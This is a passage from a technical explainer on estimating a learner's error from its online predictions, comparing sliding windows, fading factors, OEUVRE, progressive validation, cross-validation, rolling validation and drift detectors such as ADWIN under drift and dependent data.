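| Last 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The full average has the least noise of the three but the largest bias. The window of 1,000 has almost no bias, but its noise makes it the worst estimate. The best window length is about 7,500, though it is hardly better than 5,000. The true error falls by only 0.0003 between steps 9,000 and 10,000, so a developer watching a window of 1,000 will see random movements more than thirty times as large as the real improvement.

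The best window depends on the learning curve, which the developer doesn't know. Gama and colleagues suggest choosing its length according to the precision required. The estimate is noisiest when the model errs half the time. Even then, a window of 1,000 gives the error rate to within about 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, and a window of 10,000 gives it to within 1 point. This rule accounts only for noise, so the developer still has to judge whether the model changes much over the window.

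A window drops each error abruptly and has to store w of them in order to know which one to drop next. *Fading factors* avoid both by letting old errors lose weight gradually. For a constant α slightly below 1, the computer keeps two numbers, both starting at zero:

Sₜ = ℓₜ + α · Sₜ₋₁

Nₜ = 1 + α · Nₜ₋₁

The estimate is Sₜ/Nₜ, a weighted average in which an error k steps old has weight αᵏ. If α is 1, it is the full average. With α = 0.995, an error 3,000 steps old has a weight of about 0.0000003. With α = 0.999, the noise and the average age of the errors are about the same as for a window of 2,000. At step 10,000 in the example above, the estimate with α = 0.999 would have a bias of 0.0003 and noise of 0.007.

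An *exponential moving average* is simpler still:

new estimate = λ · ℓₜ + (1 − λ) · old estimate

Over a long stream, Nₜ settles at 1/(1 − α), and the fading average then follows the same rule as an exponential average with λ = 1 − α, but the two differ at the start. If an exponential average starts from the first loss and λ is 0.001, that loss still has 37% of the weight after 1,000 steps. Dividing by Nₜ avoids this, because the fading average gives the first loss less weight than any later one.

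A learner is *consistent* if its error converges to the *Bayes error*, the lowest error any model could achieve. The full running average of a consistent learner's online errors also converges to the Bayes error. For i.i.d. examples, Gama and colleagues prove the same for the average over a sliding window and for the error on a large held-out set. The fading average converges approximately to the Bayes error.

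The result for windows holds only if the window is large enough, as they note in a footnote. If w stays fixed, the estimate remains noisy however long the stream. With a Bayes error of 14% and a window of 1,000, its standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points. Their experiments used an incremental decision-tree learner on artificial streams, two of which had known Bayes errors of 14% and 26%. They report that the window size and the fading factor made little difference and that the estimates soon matched the held-out error. But their plots show the mean of ten runs, which reduces the noise by a factor of about three, and a developer usually has only one run.

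Consistency is also a strong assumption. A linear model never reaches the Bayes error when the true relationship is curved, and neither does a learner stopped early. In those cases, the developer wants to know the error of the current model.

### Scoring each example on two models

*OEUVRE* ("OnlinE Unbiased Variance-Reduced loss Estimation", October 2025) presents an estimator of that quantity. The method corrects the old estimate for the latest change in the model, so that old errors remain useful. To measure the change, it evaluates both the current model and the previous one on each new example.

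The estimate Aₜ is meant to track C(θₜ₋₁), the generalisation error of the model that predicts example zₜ. It starts at A₁ = L(z₁, θ₀), and the update is

Aₜ = L(zₜ, θₜ₋₁) + (1 − γₜ) · [Aₜ₋₁ − L(zₜ, θₜ₋₂)]

where γₜ is a weight between 0 and 1. Rearranging the terms makes the idea easier to see:

Aₜ = γₜ · L(zₜ, θₜ₋₁) + (1 − γₜ) · [Aₜ₋₁ + L(zₜ, θₜ₋₁) − L(zₜ, θₜ₋₂)]

This is an exponential moving average, except that the method shifts the old estimate by the difference between the two models' losses on zₜ before mixing it with the new loss.

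For example, suppose the old estimate in the number-guessing problem is 1.30, the previous model predicted 0.4, the current one predicts 0.5, and the next number is 1. The two losses are 0.36 and 0.25, so the shift is −0.11. With γ = 0.1, the new estimate is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 1.19 = 1.10. An ordinary exponential average would give 1.20.

The shift is useful because it is much less noisy than the losses. A hard example is hard for both models, so its difficulty cancels in the difference. If two classifiers each err on 10% of examples but differ in correctness on only 1%, the standard deviation is 0.3 for a single loss and 0.1 for the difference.

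Neither model has trained on zₜ, so both scores are fair. To avoid storing two models, the method scores zₜ on the old model, updates that model with zₜ₋₁, and then scores zₜ again. The learner therefore runs one example behind the stream. This requires one more prediction per example and enough memory to hold that example. With mini-batches, the method averages both losses over the batch and holds the whole batch back for one step.

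The estimate is unbiased for any weights fixed in advance. Averaged over all possible streams, L(zₜ, θₜ₋₂) and Aₜ₋₁ both equal the expected C(θₜ₋₂). The term in square brackets in the first formula therefore averages zero, and the rest averages the expected C(θₜ₋₁). This is a weaker result than for a single online error, which is unbiased given the past. On a particular stream, if Aₜ₋₁ is too high, Aₜ will tend to be too high as well, and the weights determine how quickly the excess shrinks.

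Setting the weights is a matter of balancing two sources of noise. A large γ discards the accumulated estimate and lets in the noise of a single loss. A small γ keeps the old estimate along with its errors, and adds up the noise of many small shifts. Let b be an upper limit on the standard deviation of a single loss, and σₜ an upper limit on that of the shift. The variance of the estimate around the current model's generalisation error is then at most Vₜ, where V₁ = b² and

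Vₜ = (γₜ · b + (1 − γₜ) · σₜ)² + (1 − γₜ)² · Vₜ₋₁

The new noise and the old error simply add, without a cross term, for the same martingale reason as in the last section. The weight that minimises this expression is

γₜ = (Vₜ₋₁ − σₜ(b − σₜ)) / (Vₜ₋₁ + (b − σₜ)²)

or 0 if the formula gives a negative number. If σₜ is at least b, the method sets γₜ to 1 and starts afresh from the newest loss. If the model never changes, σₜ is zero and the formula gives γₜ = 1/t, which makes the estimate the ordinary mean of all the losses.

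Algorithmic stability bounds σₜ, the standard deviation of the shift. If one more training example changes the loss on any possible example by at most βₜ, the learner's stability rate, then σₜ is also at most βₜ. Theorists have derived these rates for many algorithms. For online gradient descent, the rate is proportional to the learning rate, which usually falls as 1/√t. If the learner uses the running mean of its parameters, the rate is 1/t.

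This way of setting the weights fails for the 0-or-1 loss, because a tiny change in the parameters can turn a right answer into a wrong one, changing the loss by 1. The theory requires only a bound on the variance of the shift, but such bounds are harder to find in the literature.

The main convergence result is that if σₜ tends to zero, so does the average squared distance between the estimate and the current model's generalisation error. The model itself need not converge, because steps that shrink like 1/t can still add up to any distance. The variance is at most of order 1/t or σₜ, whichever is larger. For a learner whose stability rate is 1/t, the typical error therefore falls as 1/√t, as it does for a growing held-out set. If the stability rate is 1/√t, the typical error falls only as 1/t^(1/4), so ten times as much data reduces it by a factor of 1.8 instead of 3.2.

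That second rate is slower than the 1/√t at which both the bias and the noise of the full average fall in the table above, but the table assumes a smooth learning curve that the developer could not have known in advance. If the developer knows only that the algorithm is stable at rate σ, the model's error may shift by as much as wσ over a window of w steps, while the noise is of order 1/√w. The best choice of w leaves an error of order σ^(1/3), or 1/t^(1/6) when σ = 1/√t. OEUVRE has a better guarantee under the same assumption.

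For losses between 0 and b, with that b in the recursion for Vₜ, the paper also proves that the estimate after T steps is wrong by ε or more with a probability of at most

2e^(−ε²/(2V_T))

For a model that never changes, this gives an interval twice as wide as Hoeffding's. A second bound holds at every step up to T at once, so it remains valid when a developer checks the estimate repeatedly. Both bounds require the true constants in the stability rate, which are seldom known. In practice, the method estimates the constants from the first 30 steps and then restarts. Estimates that are wrong by a fixed factor don't change the rate of convergence, but if they are too small, the intervals lose their guarantee.

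### How OEUVRE performed in experiments

The experiments compared OEUVRE with sliding windows, exponential averages, fading factors and ADWIN, a method that adjusts its window when recent losses differ from older ones. Each experiment had ten runs. For each of the other methods, the researchers tried a range of settings and kept the one with the lowest average error, which they could identify only because they knew the true loss. They did not tune OEUVRE this way. The windows were at most 1,000 steps long, even in runs of 10,000 steps, so the comparison left out the long windows that did best in the example above. But the fading factors went up to 0.99999, which is close to a full average.

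In linear regression with artificial data, OEUVRE did about as well as the best-tuned sliding window, exponential average and fading factor, while ADWIN and the full running average did much worse. The second task combined the predictions of many experts by shifting weight towards those with low losses. When the experts' losses varied continuously between 0 and 1, OEUVRE had a clearly lower root-mean-square error than every tuned alternative. When the losses were all 0 or 1, it matched the best alternative for 25 and 50 experts and beat it for larger numbers, though its mean absolute error with few experts was closer to that of a mid-ranked alternative. OEUVRE therefore gives developers roughly the accuracy of the best settings without their having to find them.

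The evidence for neural networks is weaker. The researchers trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST and EMNIST-digits. They used AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the learning rate for each parameter. No stability rate is known for this case, so they replaced σₜ with a rough substitute. They multiplied each parameter's gradient by its learning rate, then took a constant times the largest product.

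At each step, the experiment gave every method the network's losses on 128 images drawn at random from the test set, rather than online errors from the training stream. Training lasted ten passes, and losses on reused training examples would have estimated training error. The researchers treated the average loss on 1,024 test images as the true value. A developer doing the same would have to hold out data.

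With 128 images per step, OEUVRE had the lowest root-mean-square and mean absolute errors on both data sets. Its average bias was also the lowest, but on MNIST the bias varied a lot from run to run. The researchers take this as a sign that the stand-in for σₜ may be inaccurate for such optimisers. With 8 images per step, ADWIN had lower errors than OEUVRE on MNIST by both measures, but on EMNIST-digits OEUVRE had the lowest root-mean-square error and the second-lowest mean absolute error.

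## Is online error a better guide than held-out data or cross-validation?

Of the three estimates, only online error needs neither reserved examples nor extra training runs. It is often the best of them for comparing two learners. A held-out set measures the error of one finished model more directly, because online error is a running average over a series of earlier models.

### What each method costs

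A developer who holds out 10% of the examples has only 90% left for training, and the score applies to the exact model trained on that 90%. Holding out more makes the score less noisy but the model worse. *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (2025) points out that researchers can reach different conclusions with different hold-out sizes and have no principled way to decide which to believe.

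In *k-fold cross-validation*, the developer splits the n examples into k equal parts, called folds, trains a model on all the folds but one and tests it on the remaining one. The developer repeats this for every fold and averages the k results. Every example is used once for testing, but the method takes more computing time than a single held-out test because it needs k training runs, plus another if the developer wants a final model trained on all the examples. Cross-validation does not test that final model.

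This comparison of the methods uses the number-guessing problem with 100 normally distributed numbers. The mean of all 100 has an expected generalisation error of 1.010. Noise is the standard deviation of each estimate around the error of the models it scores.

| Method | Training runs | Models scored | Expected estimate | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out of 10 numbers | 1 | One, trained on 90 numbers | 1.011 | 0.45 |
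| 10-fold cross-validation | 10 | Ten, each trained on 90 numbers | 1.011 | 0.14 |
| Running average | 1 | 99, trained on 1 to 99 numbers | 1.052 | 0.15 |

The running average is about as steady as cross-validation and needs a tenth of the training. The early models bias it by 0.04, which is small compared with the noise. The bias would matter more for a slower learner, whose average lags further behind its latest model.

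The noise in cross-validation is harder to analyse in general, because the k models share most of their training data. Blum and colleagues prove that the k-fold estimate is at least as accurate, on average, as a single hold-out estimate from n/k examples. Each fold gives such a hold-out estimate, and averaging k equally good estimates cannot increase the expected size of the estimation error. The k-fold estimate is strictly more accurate when k is more than 2 and less than n, provided that the learner ignores the order of the examples, the examples come from a finite set and the hold-out estimate is not always perfect.

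"Beating the Hold-Out" (Blum, Kalai and Langford, 1999) does not quantify how much k-fold cross-validation improves on a single held-out fold, and its only guarantee with a stated probability is the one for a single fold of n/k test examples. For 10,000 examples and ten folds, that guarantee puts the cross-validation estimate within 4.3 percentage points of its target with 95% probability, compared with 1.4 points for the running average of online errors. The target of cross-validation is the average true error of the k models, so no guarantee covers a final model trained on all the data without some assumption about the learner.

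Assuming that the learner is stable limits the noise in a cross-validation estimate. Jing Lei's review, *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, shows that if replacing one training example changes the loss by much less than 1/√n, the k-fold estimate is about as precise as n independent tests. Most sensible learners come close to meeting this condition when they have plenty of data. The learner that predicts from whether the number of positive training examples is odd or even does not, which is why leave-one-out cross-validation failed so badly for it.

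### The experiments of 1999

Blum and colleagues tested progressive validation on an artificial problem in which a few extra examples make a large difference. Each example has 1,000 yes/no features. One feature always matches the label, but the learner doesn't know which. It discards every feature that has disagreed with a label and predicts by majority vote of the rest.

A feature unrelated to the label survives each example with probability 1/2, so about 31 such features remain after five examples and about one after ten. If a coin flip breaks tied votes, the expected error is 43% after five examples, 24% after nine, 16% after ten and 1.5% after fourteen.

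In the first experiment, both methods set aside ten examples for testing, but progressive validation also trained on each one after testing on it. Across 1,000 repetitions at each data size, the hold-out model had a much higher error, as expected from a model trained on fewer examples.

The second experiment compared the accuracy of the error estimates. Progressive validation and the hold-out method each trained on five examples and tested on ten. Progressive validation gave the more accurate estimate, but this could have been because a low error rate is easier to estimate than one near 50%. So Blum and colleagues gave the hold-out method four more training examples, which brought its error close to that of the progressive hypothesis. Progressive validation with 15 examples in total still had a lower true error and a more accurate estimate than the hold-out method with 19.

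Progressive validation saved four examples and did better, though probably by a small margin. By the same calculation as above, the progressive hypothesis errs on 21% of new examples and the nine-example model on 24%. The noise in these estimates is about 12 and 13 percentage points respectively.

This test was very small, with ten test examples per run, and the learner's error drops sharply within the range that the experiment covered. Blum and colleagues say that the gain depends on the learning algorithm and can be large when data are scarce or when such a drop occurs slightly beyond the size of the training set. The gain also depends on which model the developer wants. Training on all 15 examples would produce a model with an error rate below 1%, and neither estimate is close to that.

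### A comparison on real data

Kääriäinen and Langford compared the methods on 29 combinations of a learning program and a real data set. The hold-out method trained on 90% of the labelled examples and tested on 10%. Progressive validation used the same split but updated the model ten times during the test phase, and cross-validation used ten folds. For each method they computed a 99% confidence upper limit on the error, and they measured the actual error on separate examples.

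Training on the test examples helped a little. The progressive hypothesis had a lower error than the hold-out model in 13 of the 29 cases, a higher one in 10 and the same in 6. In recognising letters with the decision-tree program C4.5, for example, the progressive hypothesis had an error of 11.76% and the hold-out model had an error of 12.50%.

The hold-out gave the tighter bound in 25 cases. On the MNIST handwritten digits, all three methods produced classifiers with an error of about 1.7%, but the bounds were 2.09% for the hold-out, 2.29% for cross-validation and 4.34% for progressive validation. The progressive validation bound was higher partly because the researchers spent at most an hour computing the recurrence behind the best online bound and used a looser formula where necessary.

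They also extended each limit to the final model, trained on all the labelled data. If two classifiers disagree on a fraction d of inputs, their error rates differ by at most d, and measuring d requires no labels. So they ran the final model and the scored models on unlabelled inputs, and added an upper limit on d to the limit on error. On MNIST the final model's error was 1.65%, and the limits rose to 2.84%, 3.03% and 5.05% respectively. Kääriäinen and Langford conclude that no bound is best for both accurate prediction and confidence about it.

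### Choosing between two learners

Online error is most useful for finding out which of two learners is better. A developer can run both on the same stream, subtract one learner's loss from the other's on each example, and average the differences. Each difference is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the learners' current generalisation errors, by the same proof that shows online errors are unbiased.

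Scoring two learners on the same examples, as in OEUVRE, removes much of the noise from the comparison. Suppose learner A errs on 8% of examples and learner B on 9%, with only A right on 2% and only B right on 1%. The difference in error then has a standard deviation of 0.17 per example, compared with 0.39 if the learners saw separate streams. The one-point gap reaches twice its standard error after about 1,200 examples with pairing and about 6,200 without. A shared held-out set also allows pairing, but only on the examples in that set.

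Lei calls this method *rolling validation* and uses it for model selection. The developer adds up each learner's online losses over the whole stream and picks the learner with the lowest total. This selects a rule for training on a growing stream rather than a model of one fixed size. Cross-validation at a single sample size cannot distinguish between rules for how model size should grow with the data. For example, if cross-validation on 100 examples suggests a model with 10 terms, that fits a rule of using √n terms, which would give 100 terms at 10,000 examples, but it also fits a slower-growing rule that would give 32.

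The main theorem concerns regression with squared loss and bounded predictions. Suppose the excess error falls as n^(−a₁) for the better learner and n^(−a₂) for the worse one, where a₁ is at least a₂ and at most 1. If the two rates are equal, the better learner must be ahead by a constant factor. Suppose also that replacing one past example changes the learners' predictions after i examples by amounts of order i^(−b₁) and i^(−b₂). If

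b₁ > 1/2 + a₂ − a₁/2 and b₂ > 1/2 + a₂/2

then the probability that the better learner has the lower total approaches 1 as the stream grows. With a₁ = 0.8 and a₂ = 0.5, the learners need b₁ above 0.6 and b₂ above 0.75.

The proof compares the gap between the totals with the noise in them. The gap grows as n^(1−a₂), while the ordinary noise from testing on random examples grows only as the square root of that. For a₂ = 0.5 and a million examples, ignoring constants, the gap is 1,000 and this noise is about 32. A second kind of noise comes from unusual early examples, which influence every later model, so their effects can add up instead of averaging out. The stability conditions keep this second kind small.

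Cross-validation can fail at the same task, however much data there is. In Lei's version of the number-guessing problem, the true mean μ is 0. One learner always predicts 0, and the other predicts the mean of the past numbers. With normally distributed numbers, ten-fold cross-validation picks the second, worse learner about 18% of the time, whether there are 100 numbers or a million. Lei shows that a single split chooses reliably here only if the test set grows faster than the training set, which can't happen with a fixed number of folds.

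Rolling validation picks the wrong learner about 2.5% of the time with 100 numbers and 0.2% with 10,000. The theorem doesn't quite cover this case, because it requires b₂ above 1 and the mean has b₂ of exactly 1, but the probabilities can be calculated directly. Cross-validation scores the mean only after it has seen 90% of the data. By then the mean is so close to 0 that its expected extra loss, summed over all n tests, is about 1, which is no larger than the noise. The online total also includes the mean's poor early predictions, so the expected extra loss is about ln n, which keeps growing with n.

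The early errors that make a running average a pessimistic estimate of the final model's error also help distinguish two learners. In this example, though, a developer who wrongly chooses the mean has an excess error of only about 1/n, so the choice matters mainly to someone who wants to know whether the simpler model is true.

### Online error as the length of a code

When a learner predicts probabilities and is scored by log-loss, its total online loss is about the number of bits needed to encode the whole sequence using its predictions. The log-loss on an outcome is −log₂ of the probability the learner gave it. Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so the log-losses add up to −log₂ P, where P is the probability the learner gave the whole sequence. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that for any probability distribution there is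 a code that uses about −log₂ P bits for data of probability P.

To use the code, a sender and a receiver run identical learners. Both learners have processed the same past outcomes, so they make the same prediction for the next one. The sender transmits a short code if the learners gave the actual outcome a high probability and a longer code if they gave it a low one, and then both learners update.

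One of Grünwald's examples of a partly regular sequence is 10,000 zeros and ones with four times as many zeros as ones. Suppose a learner predicts that the next digit is a one with probability (ones so far + 1)/(digits so far + 2). Its total online loss is 7,226 bits, 28% less than the 10,000 bits needed to write the digits out. On a sequence of the same length with equal numbers of zeros and ones, the total is 10,006 bits, slightly more than writing the digits out.

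Under the *minimum description length* principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, a researcher chooses the model that compresses the data most. In the principle's simplest form, the researcher adds the bits needed to describe the model to the bits needed to describe the data with the model's help. A complicated model shortens the second part but lengthens the first. Grünwald objects to this form because the length of the first part depends on the code chosen for models, as it does in Wilson's bound for compressible networks.

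The online total avoids this choice because the sender never transmits the model. Complexity still adds to the total, because a complicated model predicts poorly until it has seen enough data. In the example, the best fixed probability in hindsight, 20%, would need 7,219 bits. The learner used 7 bits more, and this excess is its regret. For a smooth model the regret is typically about ½ log₂ n bits per parameter, which is 6.6 here. If a developer drops the early errors to follow the current model more closely, the total is no longer the length of a code for the whole sequence.

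### Stopping a bad run early

Paul Mineiro, a developer at Microsoft, uses online error to judge a change to a model before the learner has gone through all the training data, a practice he calls *sub-linear debugging*. Vowpal Wabbit, a program for online learning, prints the average loss since its previous report, so a developer can compare a new run with an old one after a few minutes. Mineiro observes that most ideas are bad, and that someone who needs an hour to reject each one will test only a handful a day.

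Online error is most clearly useful for detecting software faults. Mineiro describes preparing new input features and seeing, in under a minute, an online loss much worse than in earlier runs. Adding features should not raise the lowest error the learner could reach, because it can ignore them. If the loss is worse from the start and stays worse, a bug has probably corrupted the old features.

The loss may instead start worse and slowly catch up, which suggests that the new features are sound but give the learner more to learn. Mineiro advises against waiting for such a run to overtake the old one, since that gives up the time saved. He would try to make the features easier to learn from, for example by compressing them.

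Mineiro warns that a change that improves the online loss early in training can make it worse later. In a text problem, he cut every word to its first six characters so that the learner could treat long words with the same beginning as one. The online loss was much better at first, but after an hour of training it was worse than with complete words. Keeping eight characters was slightly better than complete words on the full training set, and he supposes that nine or ten would have been best on a larger set. An early lead therefore shows only that a change helps when data are scarce, so Mineiro rejects ideas on a partial run but accepts them only after a complete one.

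A running total makes the problem worse because it still includes the early errors after the learners have changed places. Suppose two learners' excess errors fall as n^(−0.8) and n^(−0.5), and the faster learner starts with the higher error but has the lower one after example 1,000. Even with no noise, its total stays higher until about example 21,000.

Lei's *weighted* rolling validation multiplies the loss at step i by i^ξ, where ξ (xi) is a constant chosen by the developer. With ξ = 1, the faster learner's total would fall below the other's at about example 2,100. Under the conditions of the main theorem, choosing the learner with the lower weighted total still gives the better one in the long run, for any ξ. According to Lei, accuracy improves most as ξ goes from 0 to 1 and changes little between 1 and 3. Exponential weights would react faster but are too noisy for this purpose.

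### Reusing the same data to choose settings

The setting with the lowest online error among many tends to have a higher true error than its score suggests, and the same is true of held-out data and cross-validation. In *Clever Methods of Overfitting*, John Langford calls choosing parameters by test-set performance "parameter tweak overfitting".

The bound for many models at once also applies to running averages. With twenty settings fixed in advance and 10,000 examples, all twenty averages lie within 1.8 percentage points of their targets with 95% probability, a margin only slightly wider than the 1.4 points for a single run.

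If the stream continues, online evaluation can also avoid the bias from selecting a winner. A developer who picks the learner with the lowest online error at example 10,000 can discard that score and start a new average at example 10,001. The choice depended only on earlier examples, so it does not bias the new average. With a finite data set, this amounts to holding out the last part of the stream, except that the learner still trains on it.

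A developer can reuse a held-out set, scoring the exact model to be deployed and then next month's model on the same examples, whereas an online error exists only for the model that was current when the example arrived. However, reusing the set makes its error estimates less reliable, especially when each new model depends on the scores of earlier ones. The candidates are then no longer fixed in advance, so the bound for twenty settings does not apply.

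*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes Thresholdout, a method that keeps a held-out set reliable for longer by revealing less about it. The developer submits a model, and a program compares the model's average scores on the training and held-out sets. If the two are close, the program reveals only that fact, which is a single bit of information. It gives out a held-out score, with random noise added, only when the model has overfitted.

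This works because a developer who has learned little about the held-out set can have adapted little to it. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form about a million different sequences, so the next model is one of about a million that the training data and the answers could have led to. With 10,000 held-out examples, the bound for many models then gives a margin of 3.0 percentage points. If the developer had seen twenty exact error rates instead, each one of 10,001 possible values, the margin would be 9.7 points.

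## What happens when the data are not stationary or not independent?

Online error estimates the model's expected loss on the next example, given everything that came before it. For i.i.d. data this is the generalisation error. For other data, write pₜ(z) for the probability that the next example is z, given the examples so far. The proof for a single online error then gives

E[ℓₜ | past] = Σ pₜ(z) · L(z, θₜ₋₁)

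and the right-hand side need not equal C(θₜ₋₁).

The noise, meaning the loss minus this sum, still averages zero given the past. Dawid and Tewari (2022), in *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes*, use this fact for general random processes, without assuming stationarity or independence. The guarantee for the running average also still holds, because its proof otherwise requires only that losses lie between 0 and 1. For 10,000 examples, the 95% margin around the average expected loss on the next example is still 0.014, whatever process generates the data. That average may not be what a developer wants to know.

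### Drift

*Drift* is change over time in the distribution that produces the data. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) distinguishes two types. In *real drift*, the relationship between input and answer changes, as when new strains of an illness alter what a set of symptoms implies. In *virtual drift*, only the mix of inputs changes, as when a weather model trained on autumn data receives winter data. Virtual drift can also raise the error, because a model may have learned good rules only for the inputs common during training. Either type can be sudden or gradual, and old conditions can return, as holiday shopping does every year.

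If the data drift but the examples are independent, the error on each new example is still an unbiased estimate of the model's expected error at that moment, but the running average lags behind. Suppose a model errs on 5% of examples for 9,000 steps, and then the data change and it errs on 30% of the next 1,000. The running average is then 7.5%, a quarter of the current error rate. If the learner adapts and its error rate returns to 5%, the average is still 6.3% after another 9,000 examples.

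Online error can rise because the data distribution changed or because training damaged the model. A developer can distinguish these causes by scoring a frozen copy of an earlier model on the same examples. If the examples are independent, the frozen copy's expected loss can change only if the distribution changes.

### Dependence

Even if the distribution never changes, online error can be far from generalisation error when the examples depend on each other. For example, suppose each label in a stream of yes/no labels repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, so half the labels are "yes" in the long run. A learner that always predicts the previous label has an online error of 10%. But at each step its model is a constant prediction, "yes" or "no", which has a generalisation error of 50% on a label drawn independently from the long-run distribution.

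*The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data* (Agarwal and Duchi, 2011) uses a process of this kind to show that low regret does not guarantee low generalisation error. Over 10,000 labels, the learner makes about 1,000 mistakes and the best constant prediction in hindsight makes about 4,880, so the regret is about −3,880. Online-to-batch conversion would therefore imply an error of about 11% for one of the learner's models picked at random, but every one of them has a generalisation error of 50%.

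The right error measure depends on how the user will use the predictions. If they forecast each label after seeing the previous one, they will be wrong 10% of the time, and online error is the right measure. A user who stops updating the model will do much worse. A frozen prediction is wrong 10% of the time on the next label, 34% on the fifth and 45% on the tenth, and its average error over the next 100 labels is 48%.

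### What can still be proved for dependent data

In the example above, the influence of the last label fades with time. Data with this property are called *mixing*. Agarwal and Duchi measure how fast the influence fades with a coefficient φ(k), which is twice the largest possible difference between the probability of an event k steps ahead, given the past, and its long-run probability. For independent data, φ(1) is zero. For the repeating labels, φ(k) is 0.8ᵏ, which falls below 0.001 after 31 steps.

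Their argument is that an example τ steps in the future is almost a fresh draw, so the current model's loss on it would be almost an unbiased estimate of generalisation error. By the time that example arrives, however, the learner has a newer model, and the computer records that model's loss instead. The two losses are close if the learner changes its parameters slowly. For convex losses, if θ̄ is the average of the models and θ* the best single model, this gives

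E[C(θ̄)] ≤ C(θ*) + E[R]/n + GD·φ(τ) + (τ − 1)·(G/n)·(2D + κ₁ + … + κₙ)

Here R is the regret, G bounds the length of the gradients, D is the largest distance between any two permitted models, and κₜ bounds how far the model moves at step t. The bound holds for any whole number τ. A large τ makes the dependence term GD·φ(τ) small but the last term large. With independent data and τ = 1, both terms are zero, leaving the usual conversion bound.

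SGD with a learning rate proportional to 1/√t has κₜ of about D/√t. For a million repeating labels, the best choice is τ = 21, and dependence adds about 0.05·GD to a bound that would otherwise be of order 0.001·GD. The learner that copies the last label gets no useful guarantee, because it moves a distance D whenever the label changes. In the high-probability version of the bound, the noise is roughly what n/τ independent examples would give.

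These results answer a question that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had left open, and they apply to non-stationary data as long as the distribution converges to a stationary one. But to use the bound, a developer has to know how fast the dependence fades, and can rarely work that out from the data.

Dawid and Tewari drop even the mixing requirement. They average a learner's expected loss on each next example, given the past, over the stream and compare this with the best single model. For yes-or-no predictions, they prove that a set of models is learnable in this sense under every process if and only if it is learnable against an opponent who chooses the worst possible sequence.

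This is a much stronger requirement than learnability from i.i.d. data. For example, rules that answer "yes" for every number above some threshold have VC dimension 1, so they are easy to learn from independent examples. But an opponent can always pick a number between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes", and declare the learner's answer wrong. Some threshold still fits all the answers, so the opponent can do this indefinitely. For such a set of rules, no learner can guarantee that its final model will have an expected excess error below 1/8 on this measure, however long the stream.

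Dependence may also never fade. In one of Dawid and Tewari's examples, every answer contains the same random offset, drawn once at the start. Suppose the numbers to guess are readings from one sensor, each the sum of the sensor's fixed offset and fresh noise, both with variance 1. The mean of the past readings approaches the sensor's offset, so the expected online error approaches 1, the lowest possible. If the developer moves the finished model to another sensor with its own offset, the expected error is 3, and more data from the first sensor would not reveal this.

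### Short windows and drift detectors

The simplest remedy for drift is a sliding window. In the example where the error jumps from 5% to 30%, a window of 1,000 gives 17.5% after 500 new examples and the correct 30% after 1,000. A window of 50 adjusts much sooner, but even at a steady true error of 5%, its estimate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. *OEUVRE*'s guarantees do not apply here, because they assume i.i.d. data.

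A *drift detector* looks for a change in the errors and raises an alarm, after which the developer or the program can retrain the model on recent data. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which chooses its own window length. It keeps a window of recent errors and, as new ones arrive, compares the averages of the older and newer parts at different split points. If the older part has n₀ errors and the newer part n₁, with n errors in all, ADWIN drops the older part when the averages differ by more than

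ε = √( ½ · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ) )

where δ is a small probability that the developer sets. The window therefore grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change.

Bifet and Gavaldà, in *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams*, give two guarantees for ADWIN. If the expected error has not changed within the window, the probability that ADWIN shrinks the window at a given step is at most δ. If the expected errors of the two parts differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN drops the older part with probability at least 1 − δ. (The paper prints a threshold smaller by a factor of √2, but Hoeffding's inequality supports the larger one given here.) ADWIN stores a compressed summary of the window, so its memory use and its time per example are proportional to log n.

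In the example, with δ = 0.001, ADWIN would typically detect the jump after about 140 new examples, and the guarantee applies after about 600. The remaining window gives an estimate near 30%, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. A rise from 5% to 7% would probably never cause an alarm, because with only 9,000 old examples the threshold stays above 3 points however many new ones arrive.

ADWIN's guarantees assume independent inputs, so dependence can cause false alarms. Suppose a model always answers "yes" on the stream of repeating labels. Its error rate is a steady 50%, but its mistakes come in runs averaging ten, which makes the averages about three times as variable as with independent errors. With a window of 1,000, the threshold is about 5.5 standard deviations for independent errors but only about 1.8 for these runs of errors, so ADWIN would often drop good data.

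Khan and Sadaoui tested 15 drift-handling methods on artificial streams of 40,000 examples with three known changes, and on real records of electricity prices and network traffic. Five of the detectors work like the control charts that factories use to monitor quality. Of these five, FTDD led to the best predictions on streams with sudden changes and the worst on the real streams. It compares recent and older errors using an exact statistical test. The experiments used default settings and a fixed window of 50, so tuning might change the order. In *Online Learning with Adaptive Rebalancing in Nonstationary Environments*, Malialis, Panayiotou and Polycarpou (2020) say that no detector works well for every kind of drift, and that detectors suited to sudden changes may miss gradual or recurring ones.

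### Held-out sets that need replacing

A held-out set collected before the data changed measures the error on the old distribution, so under drift the developer has to keep replacing it. Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, call this periodic holdout evaluation. Holding out 1,000 new examples every 10,000 steps removes a tenth of the data from training, unless the learner trains on each set after the test. Periodic holdout can also miss a disturbance that begins and ends between two tests. Haug et al. recommend it only when both the data and the model are known to be stable, and otherwise prefer test-then-train.

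They also describe running k copies of the learner in parallel, with each new example used to test one copy chosen at random and to train the others. This allows statistical tests of the difference between two methods but takes about k times as much computing. The evaluation method can matter a great deal. For the same type of decision tree on the Covertype data set, they found published accuracies ranging from 66.8% to 80.3%, and attribute such disagreements to differences in evaluation.

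When data are dependent, a gap in time should separate the held-out set from the training data. In the stream of repeating labels, a constant prediction appears to have a 10% error when tested on the label right after training, and an error of almost exactly 50% when tested after a gap of 30 labels.

### What shuffling hides

Many developers shuffle a data set before training on it. Each example in a single pass is then a random pick from those not yet used, which is almost an independent draw from the whole data set if it is large. The running average and a randomly chosen held-out set therefore both estimate the error on the whole data set.

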